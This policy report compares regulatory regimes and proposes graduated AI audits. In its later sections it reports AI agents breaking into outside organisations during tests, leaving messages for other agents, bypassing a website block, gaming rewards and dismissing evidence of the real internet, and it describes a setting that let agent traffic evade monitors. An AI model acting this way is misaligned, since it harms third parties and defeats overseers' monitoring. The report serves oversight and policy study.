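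Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's MCAS flight-control software. The FAA had delegated certification work to Boeing and depended on the company to report bad news, while Boeing's managers were under strong pressure to keep the project cheap and on schedule. Delegation was not the only cause of the crashes, and the FAA also made mistakes.

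In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work for the FAA, and the results were a fairly clear warning about the company's culture. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives, 39% of those who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results stayed inside the company and did not lead the FAA to take back the work.

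Congress responded with a law that strengthened the FAA's control over delegation and required an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with this authority. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. Its February 2024 report described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, and many found its safety procedures confusing. Boeing had reorganised the unit that did the FAA's work to give managers less chance to interfere, but managers could still affect its members' pay and their risk of being laid off.

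The review panel began its work before January 2024, when a door plug blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. By then, Boeing had been promising to improve for five years. The blowout is more evidence of how slowly a large company's culture can change, even after two disasters and with regulators watching.

The FAA took back part of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, the final approval before it can enter service, and the FAA began issuing all of these itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's broader authorisation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue certificates again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the others. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with more authority than it had just after the crashes but less than it had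 before them. Alternating weeks is a clever way to restore trust gradually, because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing approved with those its own inspectors checked.

The Boeing case suggests that technical skill and a good record are not enough to justify delegation if the company's own staff are afraid to object. One company's failure can't show that delegation is generally unsafe. Aircraft makers worked under some form of it for decades while flying became much safer, and FAA officials without specialist knowledge might have missed the same fault.

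### The FDA's attempt to certify software developers

The FDA's software pre-certification pilot came closer than any other scheme here to judging companies by their culture and maturity. The agency's usual reviews were designed for physical devices that change slowly, but medical software can change every few weeks, so in 2017 the FDA proposed to assess the developer first. A company that showed "organisational excellence" could release low-risk software without a prior review, or get a shorter review for riskier products. It would also send the agency data on how its software performed in use.

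From more than 100 applicants, the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and start-ups such as Pear Therapeutics. It planned to assess companies on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Officials visited the companies to learn how they worked. Companies could use their own measures to show that they met the principles, so one might point to how quickly it fixed faults and another to how it dealt with complaints. They didn't have to collect new data just for the FDA, but their results were hard to compare.

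The legal problem was more serious. American law required the FDA to assess the safety and effectiveness of devices, and it could not substitute a good opinion of the developer for that assessment. In 2018, several senators questioned whether the agency had the authority to run the programme. The FDA tried to run the pilot within an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device, but few suitable products came through it. When the agency approved a new kind of device this way, it also could not limit the resulting classification to companies in the pilot. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

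The pilot provides almost no evidence on whether excellent developers make safer software. No company gained a general right to skip the normal legal requirements, so the FDA had no group of lightly reviewed products whose safety it could compare with the rest. The agency had also picked the nine companies from volunteers, so they probably included few developers like Birch. After five years, the FDA had sensible principles but no tested way to use them to decide who deserved lighter review.

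The pilot may be a useful warning for lawmakers who want to reward AI developers for maturity. They would have to decide in advance what evidence a developer needs to qualify as excellent, which duties that status can reduce, and how a developer loses it.

### Performance Track and the companies that liked attention

The EPA ran the National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. To join, a factory or other site needed a good record of obeying environmental law, a formal environmental management system and a history of improvements. It also had to promise further improvements, such as using less water, and report on them every year. In return, the EPA praised it publicly, made it a low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some paperwork and other administrative rules. Membership grew to more than 500 sites.

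The EPA called members of its Performance Track programme top environmental performers, but had trouble showing that they were. Its inspector general examined 30 members in 2007 and found that only two had met all their promises. An ambitious site could miss one target and still have improved a lot, but the inspector general also found that some members had worse records on compliance or toxic releases than was typical in their industries.

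Coglianese and Nash studied the programme for years, using surveys, interviews and comparisons between members and similar sites that had not joined. Their fullest account, *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), found no good evidence that members consistently performed better. Members differed more clearly in that their managers liked public recognition and contact with the government. A site with equally good or better environmental practices might stay out because its managers saw no point in applying.

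The finding is a serious problem for any voluntary scheme that rewards good companies, because a company can want the reward without deserving it. If an AI regulator offered fewer inspections to developers with an approved safety culture, one developer might apply because it had a large public-affairs team, while a careful start-up that avoids publicity might not.

Performance Track is much weaker evidence that lighter checks cause harm. Members still had to obey nearly all the same environmental laws, and inspectors could visit if they suspected a violation. The EPA closed the programme in 2009 after critical press coverage and a change of administration, not because of a disaster.

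### Why adding checks has worked better than removing them

The six schemes differ in the evidence that regulators needed and in what a mistake about a company could cost:

| Scheme | How the regulator chose companies | What changed for them | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's Action Matrix | Inspection findings and reported indicators | More inspections, and eventually an order to shut down | Unnecessary inspections at a sound plant |
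| APRA's capital add-ons | Incidents, reviews and long inquiries | More capital and a repair plan | Lower returns for a sound bank's shareholders |
| EPA's high priority violators | Violations | More inspections and larger fines | Excessive penalties for a plant that would have improved anyway |
| FAA's delegation to Boeing | Expertise and experience | Its own employees approved much of the design | An unsafe aircraft carries passengers |
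| FDA's pre-certification | Appraisal of the organisation | A faster review, which never became law | Faulty software reaches patients |
| EPA's Performance Track | Past compliance, management systems and promises | Fewer routine inspections | Pollution goes unnoticed for longer |

Regulators usually add checks in response to something that has already happened, such as a yellow finding or an illegal release of benzene, so they don't need to judge the managers' character. To remove checks, they have to predict that the company will behave well with less oversight. The EPA and the FDA both struggled to find evidence for such a prediction, even with willing companies and years to work on it.

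Regulators can also correct a mistake more easily when they have added checks than when they have removed them. If the NRC wrongly moves a sound plant to column 3, the extra inspection will probably find little and the plant can leave that column. When the FAA delegated too much of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing, it also lost much of the information that could have revealed the mistake.

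The schemes that tighten oversight reward improvement only by returning a company to normal. Commonwealth Bank's add-on ended in 2022, and a nuclear plant that leaves column 4 can return to normal inspections. Neither gets lighter oversight than normal for having a good culture. An AI regulator could copy this fairly safely, since Birch would have a reason to improve and Alder would keep its normal checks.

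However, the comparison is less one-sided than the list of failures suggests. People remember delegation to Boeing because two aircraft crashed, while thousands of uneventful approvals by private experts attract no attention. Nobody has randomly assigned similar companies to tightening or relaxing schemes and compared the results. Tightening has also failed, as the acid damage at Davis-Besse and the years of little progress at ANZ show. The evidence moderately supports adding checks after bad conduct. On removing checks, it shows mainly that regulators have had trouble identifying which companies deserve fewer, and it shows much less about how often removing them causes harm.

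### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Regulators of nuclear plants and factories can learn from many similar sites. The United States has more than 90 operating reactors, so when a pump fails at one, the NRC can check whether the same type is failing at others. Blundell and colleagues had more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of plants. Ten frontier developers would have provided 270 over the same period, and their models and products would have changed several times. An AI regulator could not estimate the effect of its penalties nearly as precisely.

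Banking is a closer match in this respect, because a few large banks dominate the Australian market. APRA could spend six months studying one of them, and an AI regulator could do much the same with one developer. But APRA took more than four years to lift Commonwealth Bank's add-on, and a frontier developer could release about 14 major models in that time. A regulator that wanted its extra checks to affect the next model would have to finish them much sooner.

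These industries also produce frequent small failures. Most findings at nuclear plants are green, and a factory's emissions can slightly exceed a limit without killing anyone, so officials can see how a company responds to problems before a disaster. AI already has some failures like these. The damage from the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was limited enough for people to investigate and learn from it. Developers also have near misses in testing, when a model does something dangerous in a controlled environment. But they don't have to report all of them, so a regulator may hear about only some.

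AI also lacks an agreed way to judge how serious a small failure is. NRC engineers can often estimate how much a broken valve raises the chance of core damage, because they understand how the valve, the pumps and the backup power work together. No one can estimate with similar confidence how much a skipped hacking test raises the chance of a catastrophic attack. An AI regulator could still use colour ratings, but the choice between white and yellow would depend much more on expert opinion, and a developer would have more room to dispute it.

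The NRC has resident inspectors at the plants, so it can learn about a problem from a conversation in the control room as well as from a quarterly report. Frontier AI developers have no resident inspectors. Under the American state laws, regulators rely mostly on documents and incident reports, and Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. The standing team of government examiners that ARI proposes would fill part of this gap. Until something like it exists, a regulator that varied its oversight by company would often rely on what each company chose to tell it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

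AI regulators have one advantage over nuclear regulators, who cannot melt down a reactor to see whether its safeguards work. Testers can try to misuse an exact copy of a model before it is released to the public. If a developer says a model cannot help with a hospital break-in, the regulator can have testers try to get that help from it. Such tests would catch some of the careless developers that a review of culture missed, but they would not reveal weaknesses in the company itself.

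## Have AI companies' safety reputations predicted their conduct?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published new grades for nine AI companies, based on evidence collected up to June 3. Over the next few months OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Some of the break-ins had happened by June 3, but the reviewers didn't know about them. Comparing the grades with the break-ins is therefore a rough test of whether a company's reputation for safety matches what it does when outsiders can't see.

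### How reviewers graded nine companies

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and the harm a company's products already cause. They used company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

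| Company | Overall grade and score (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
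| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Letter grades make some differences look bigger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff.

A low grade can also result as much from a lack of published information as from bad practice. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on whistleblowing, because these companies had published almost nothing about it but had no reported cases of retaliation. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, replied that the index did not suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

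The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also accepts that, by focusing on documented practices, it may undervalue safety culture.

### What the companies disclosed

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents, which are models working on tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face during tests of how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed chances to prevent it. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents and had reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected software and restarted the tests, and the break-in followed within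 days.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on July 19, linked the attack to OpenAI's models on July 20 and disclosed the link on July 21.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

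By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. By September 26 the company had warned more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

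Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines could reach the internet, although Anthropic had instructed Claude that they couldn't. Neither company was monitoring the tests in real time. Claude broke into the systems of three organisations without any of them noticing, and in the worst case it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

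That search missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. (The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests.)

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, but had given too little attention to tests, especially those run by outside firms. A company with a well-funded safety programme can evidently still overlook an activity that its managers consider part of safety.

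CNN reported in August that one of Meta's models had also broken into another company during testing. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### Whether the higher-graded companies did better

Anthropic's record looks somewhat better than OpenAI's, as their grades would suggest. Its incidents were smaller, its models did not work together, and it started contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three cases. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic overlooked the January incident for about seven months and began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google's model broke into more companies than Meta's, although Google has the higher grade.

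The four companies that have confirmed break-ins hold the top four places in the index. Assuming the other five have had none, the chance of this would be only 1 in 126 if the ranking were unrelated to break-ins. A regulator that judged companies only by confirmed break-ins would therefore conclude that higher-ranked companies were more likely to suffer them.

This is most likely because the companies at the top have more capable models and test them more. A model that is bad at hacking won't break into anything by accident, and no accident can happen during hacking tests that a developer never runs. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess in the testing at DeepSeek and Mistral. Such a company may have had no accidents because of the same neglect that led to its F grade.

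Lower-graded companies have also had other kinds of failures. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors. A count of accidents during testing would leave out this harm because it came from a public product. But the reviewers knew about it when they graded xAI, so it isn't evidence that the grade predicted xAI's conduct.

Four companies are far too few to settle the matter. A correlation between their scores and a measure of their conduct would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There is no agreed measure of conduct either, because choosing one would require deciding how many small intrusions are as bad as one large one. The companies also ran different numbers of tests, with different models, and searched their records in different ways.

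Some of the reviewers' specific criticisms were more useful than the grades. They noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after the company had been using it widely internally for some time, and they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal OpenAI research model. But the reviewers also praised Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not want), and Anthropic later said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents.

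### Why candid companies can look worse

An incident becomes public only if it happens, somebody notices it, and somebody discloses it. Suppose Alder has fewer incidents than Birch but is much better at finding them:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 10 | 40 |
| Share that the company finds | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those that it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 8 | 2 |

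A regulator that counted published incidents would conclude that Alder was four times as bad as Birch, when the reverse is true. If the regulator also used the count to decide how often to inspect each company, Alder could reduce its inspections by looking less hard for incidents.

Anthropic's own count of break-ins rose from zero to three and then to four because it kept looking. The affected organisations had not noticed the first three, so without Anthropic's search the public would probably still not know about them. OpenAI has warned that its published cases do not show how often its models misbehave (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The warning is correct, although it also suits OpenAI's interests.

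A company that discloses many incidents may still withhold others. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found about 17,000 posts on it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. It also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

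Prompt disclosures can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded in September that its models had tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. A regulator that punished every correction would encourage companies to delay disclosure until their lawyers were sure of every detail, so the affected organisations would hear about the break-ins later.

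### Protecting prompt reports and penalising concealment

Aviation has a remedy for this problem. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to a confidential system run by NASA. If the pilot does so within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA will not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The nuclear regulator recently decided, with a similar aim, not to count certain problems against a plant that finds them itself.

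Protection for AI developers would need similar limits. If Birch deliberately skipped a required test, reporting the resulting break-in should not excuse the skipped test, because leniency can make misconduct profitable. Birch would still have to warn the organisation attacked by its model and help repair the damage.

Penalties for concealment are the other part of the remedy, but on their own they can encourage a company not to look. Suppose a developer's model has broken into another organisation's systems, and there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out by themselves. With invented figures, the developer's choices might cost it this much:

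| What the developer does | Cost if outsiders find out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the incident and reports it | Already public | $2 million in extra inspections |
| Finds it and hides it | $50 million | $10 million |
| Never looks for it | $5 million | $1 million |

A developer that has found the incident will report it, because hiding it costs five times as much. But a developer that thinks ahead will prefer not to search. The regulator could make reporting cheaper, or it could require searches and add a fine of, say, $20 million for not searching. That fine would raise the expected cost of not searching to $5 million, so searching and reporting would be the best choice as long as the search costs less than $3 million. Inspectors would still have to check that the search was serious, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though the company was trying to find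 them.

AI companies have started to make voluntary rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case and ask the company to disclose it. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Anthropic is also setting up a regular process with criteria for what it reports and when. These rules would help most if they covered episodes like the one on the German wiki, which a company can decide is not a security incident. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish and gives priority to new kinds of behaviour, so outsiders can't use its list to work out whether the number of cases is rising or falling.

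A regulator could learn more from delays than from the number of incidents. The time between an incident and its discovery partly reflects the quality of a company's monitoring, while the time between discovery and notification better reflects its willingness to share bad news. The regulator should penalise only the delay in notification, because if finding an old incident made a company look worse, its managers would have a reason not to search old records.

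### Whether safety commitments last

A company's published promises are another part of its reputation. Successive versions of the safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly support ARI's complaint that all three have weakened or sidestepped their promises, although the changes are not equally serious:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities | In 2026, to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do |
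| OpenAI | In 2023, to release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards | In 2025, to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | In 2024, to halt release or development, or take other precautions, if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready | The index's reviewers judge that later versions effectively void the commitment to pause |

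Anthropic's change is the clearest retreat, because the company gave up a firm promise to stop unilaterally. OpenAI added an exception that it can use only if it announces that it is doing so, judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's original promise was already fairly weak, since the company could take other precautions instead of halting. The reviewers say Meta, which ranks fourth, has also weakened its commitment to pause.

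The companies' main reason is competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's precautions achieve much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

This argument has some force. If Alder stops and Birch releases an equally dangerous model a month later, Alder's sacrifice may have delayed the danger by only a month. But Alder's managers also benefit from believing the argument, and they decide whether it applies. One of the index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

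An exception that depends on competitors' conduct can also apply much more often than it seems to. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. If the chances are independent, at least one will do so in about 65% of years (1 − 0.9^10). The other nine could then all relax their safeguards, so the least careful company would influence the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than the competitor limits the damage, but OpenAI could meet that condition without being very careful.

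Companies that make weaker safety promises don't always act less safely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February after noticing a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and in the summer it paused the riskier ones for several weeks. Neither company had to wait for its competitors to do the same.

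But these pauses covered only part of the companies' work, and the companies chose when to end them. Stopping an entire project for a year would be much harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support a wider pause, but only if many well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms outsiders could verify. They have not specified what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

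### What METR learned from inside access

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training against such behaviour. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

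METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did contain some unflattering material. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

METR had already criticised another part of an earlier Anthropic report in May. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic again shared unpublished material with METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

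METR's explanation for the low risk matters a great deal to a regulator judging the organisation. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't yet do serious damage, their safety is weak evidence about the company's culture or maturity. Birch could be equally safe this year with much worse habits. Limited capability will also stop protecting people as the models improve, whereas a sound process might continue to do so.

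Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see unpublished material. For the investigation of its four incidents, it also agreed to let employees share confidential information and to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. Companies that let such investigators in will receive more published criticism than companies that keep them out, so the volume of criticism, like the number of incidents, is a poor basis for comparing developers.

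Anthropic had the best grade in the index, but METR found the company's monitoring weaker than it looked from outside. The index's reviewers had to work mostly from public evidence, so they may have given Anthropic too much credit. Lowering its grade might not make the ranking more accurate, though, because the evidence on the other companies could overstate their safety as much or more. A regulator would need similar access to all the companies to compare them fairly.

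## Combining a common minimum with checks that vary

Studying an AI developer from the inside, as METR has done, takes skilled people a long time, and no government has enough of them to study every developer equally closely. One compromise is to require the same minimum level of safety from every developer of a comparably dangerous model, but to vary the depth and frequency of inspections, the help offered and some deadlines from company to company.

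Alder, Birch and Cedar would all have to show, before release, that their models could not help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Each could choose its own safeguards, as supporters of management-based regulation want. Auditors would spend more time at Birch than at Alder, and Cedar would get free advice on testing and a few extra months to file its first yearly report. Cedar would not get extra time for the hacking test, because it could then release an untested model before the new deadline.

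The best argument for combining a common minimum with checks that vary is that the regulator's mistakes do less harm. Suppose officials wrongly conclude that a developer has reformed, and they stop the extra visits. The developer still has to run every test and undergo a yearly audit, and a court can still punish a breach. If officials had relaxed the tests instead, the developer could legally release a dangerous model.

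### What auditors see at each assurance level

Checks can vary in depth as well as frequency. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level gives more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if the conclusion is bad, so an auditor could report with high assurance that Birch's safeguards are terrible.

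| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Rough cost | When it might be ready (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, tested from outside with its safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents and interviews, over a few weeks or months | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Some inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
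| 3, high | Every model in full, any record or decision, and live monitoring, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced visits by several separate teams | Very little, except that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

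Suppose Birch announces that it tested its latest model for hacking and found nothing alarming. At level 1, auditors could run their own tests on the model, but they would mostly have to believe Birch's account of how it decided to release the model. At level 2, they could repeat some of Birch's tests, read the release checklist and ask the engineers who signed it what they had checked. At level 3, they would have watched Birch make the decision. A level 4 audit is meant to reveal even a second model that Birch had trained in secret.

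Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors could already work at this level, and it gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment, although some professions would not call such a brief review an audit. For the most advanced developers, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, because auditors at that level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. As an illustration, they suggest applying level 2 to any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

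They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. One obstacle is proving that nothing is missing, because an employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Auditors therefore need to account for the company's computing power and notice changes almost as they happen. Another obstacle is that the records that would reassure an outsider are among the company's most valuable secrets. Researchers had tested software that lets both sides keep their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that no company was selling.

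Since then, a few outsiders have worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two such visits, in which evaluators had access somewhat like an employee's. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not question the model involved. Each visit examined a small part of one company in depth, whereas level 3 would cover the whole company for years.

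### Adding a company's record

The recommended levels depend on how close a company is to the frontier. Alder and Birch have equally capable models, so both would get level 2, however differently they treat risk. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to examine safety culture as part of a company's governance, but when they wrote they knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's culture. They also say higher levels may suit situations where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

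A record-based version could still set a developer's starting level by its closeness to the frontier, then raise the level for bad conduct. It probably should not lower the level for good conduct. Moving a trusted developer from level 2 to level 1 would save roughly half a million dollars per audit. The earlier example had three weak developers out of ten, and officials who could identify trustworthy developers 80% of the time. In that case, a yearly saving of this size would justify the change only if it added less than about $5 million a year in expected harm at each weak developer they misjudged. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, that limit equals an extra risk of 0.05 percentage points a year.

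The right checks also depend on the kind of misconduct. Level 2 audits can detect sloppy work, so a developer that forgets tests mainly needs them more often. But level 2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Once inspectors catch a developer hiding a bad result, auditors can no longer reasonably assume this, and they need the power to open any record.

A full level 3 audit may not be available when the regulator needs one. The regulator could still use some of the audit's simpler methods, such as placing a team in the company's offices, letting the team interview anyone, and having it review each major decision before the company acts.

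### Four developers under five approaches

Consider four invented companies:

- **Alder** earns $10 billion a year and has a frontier model. It once delayed a release until its engineers had dealt with a dangerous ability.
- **Birch** earns $4 billion a year and has an equally capable model. It copied Alder's safety plan and skipped a required hacking test in March.
- **Cedar** has forty staff, $50 million in revenue and a model two months behind the best. It plans to publish the weights.
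- **Dogwood** has thirty staff and a weak model that writes product descriptions for online shops.

| Approach | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | Full tests and a yearly audit | Same as Alder | Same as Alder, at its own expense | No hacking safeguards, because its model can't help hackers | Auditors spend as long at Alder as at Birch, and Cedar may struggle to pay |
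| Duties by size | Heaviest duties | Same as Alder | Basic information and incident reports | None | Cedar's model is dangerous but gets few checks |
| Plans written by each developer | A detailed plan that staff follow | A copied plan that staff ignore | A good plan that it lacks the staff to carry out | A short plan that it hardly needs | Protection is weakest where managers are careless or overstretched |
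| Oversight by conduct | Fewer inspections | Monthly inspections and rising fines | Close watch until it has a record | An occasional visit | Alder could decline unnoticed, and a first breach could be the disaster |
| Combination | Full tests and a yearly level 2 audit | Same tests, with a level 2 team there all year | Same tests, with a subsidised level 2 audit before it publishes the weights | Registration and a random test for dangerous abilities | It needs many skilled auditors and a regulator that resists pressure |

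Cedar is the hardest case. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of Alder's revenue but 2% of Cedar's, so there is a good case for a public subsidy. The subsidy would not change the result Cedar needs from the audit. If the auditors find that its model can help with a hospital break-in, Cedar cannot publish the weights, even if it then runs out of money.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a small start-up might abandon a product if it could not cope with even a low-level audit. But Dogwood's light treatment depends on its model really being weak, and they also point out that a generally weak model can be dangerous in one area if its developer trained it on the right data. The random test should therefore check for particular dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, rather than general ability.

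The combination improves Alder least, because Alder gets the same yearly audit as it would under a single standard. Its practices could still decline for months before anyone noticed.

### Rules for changing the level of checks

If officials can raise and lower checks as they please, Birch will lobby them and Alder will worry about annoying them. The regulator could avoid much of this by publishing a schedule in advance, for example:

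| What happens | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips a required test | A level 2 team stays all year | The developer completes every test for two major releases in a row |
| It hides a result or punishes someone for reporting a danger | Auditors can open any record and arrive unannounced | After two years, a different team confirms that the problem is gone |
| Its model causes a serious incident | Auditors review the causes within eight weeks | The repairs pass a test |
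| It replaces its chief executive or head of safety, or merges with another company | Any favourable rating lapses, and auditors make a short visit | Auditors confirm that the old safeguards still work |
| A year passes after a favourable audit | The rating expires | The developer passes a new audit |

Every trigger in this schedule is an event, not an official's opinion of the company's attitude. Auditors would also need a rule for companies that withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that they draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

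The checks are deliberately easier to tighten than to relax. One proven lapse is enough to bring in the extra team, but removing it requires two complete releases. Birch releases once every 110 days, so this takes it at least seven months.

Favourable ratings have to expire because they describe the company at one moment. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when a developer makes an important change to a model or its safeguards. They would reassess governance and culture, which change more slowly, once or twice a year. Nobody has yet agreed how big a change must be to count as important, so a schedule would need examples. Without them, a small adjustment to a filter could trigger a full audit, or a developer could replace half its safeguards and keep its certificate by describing the work as maintenance.

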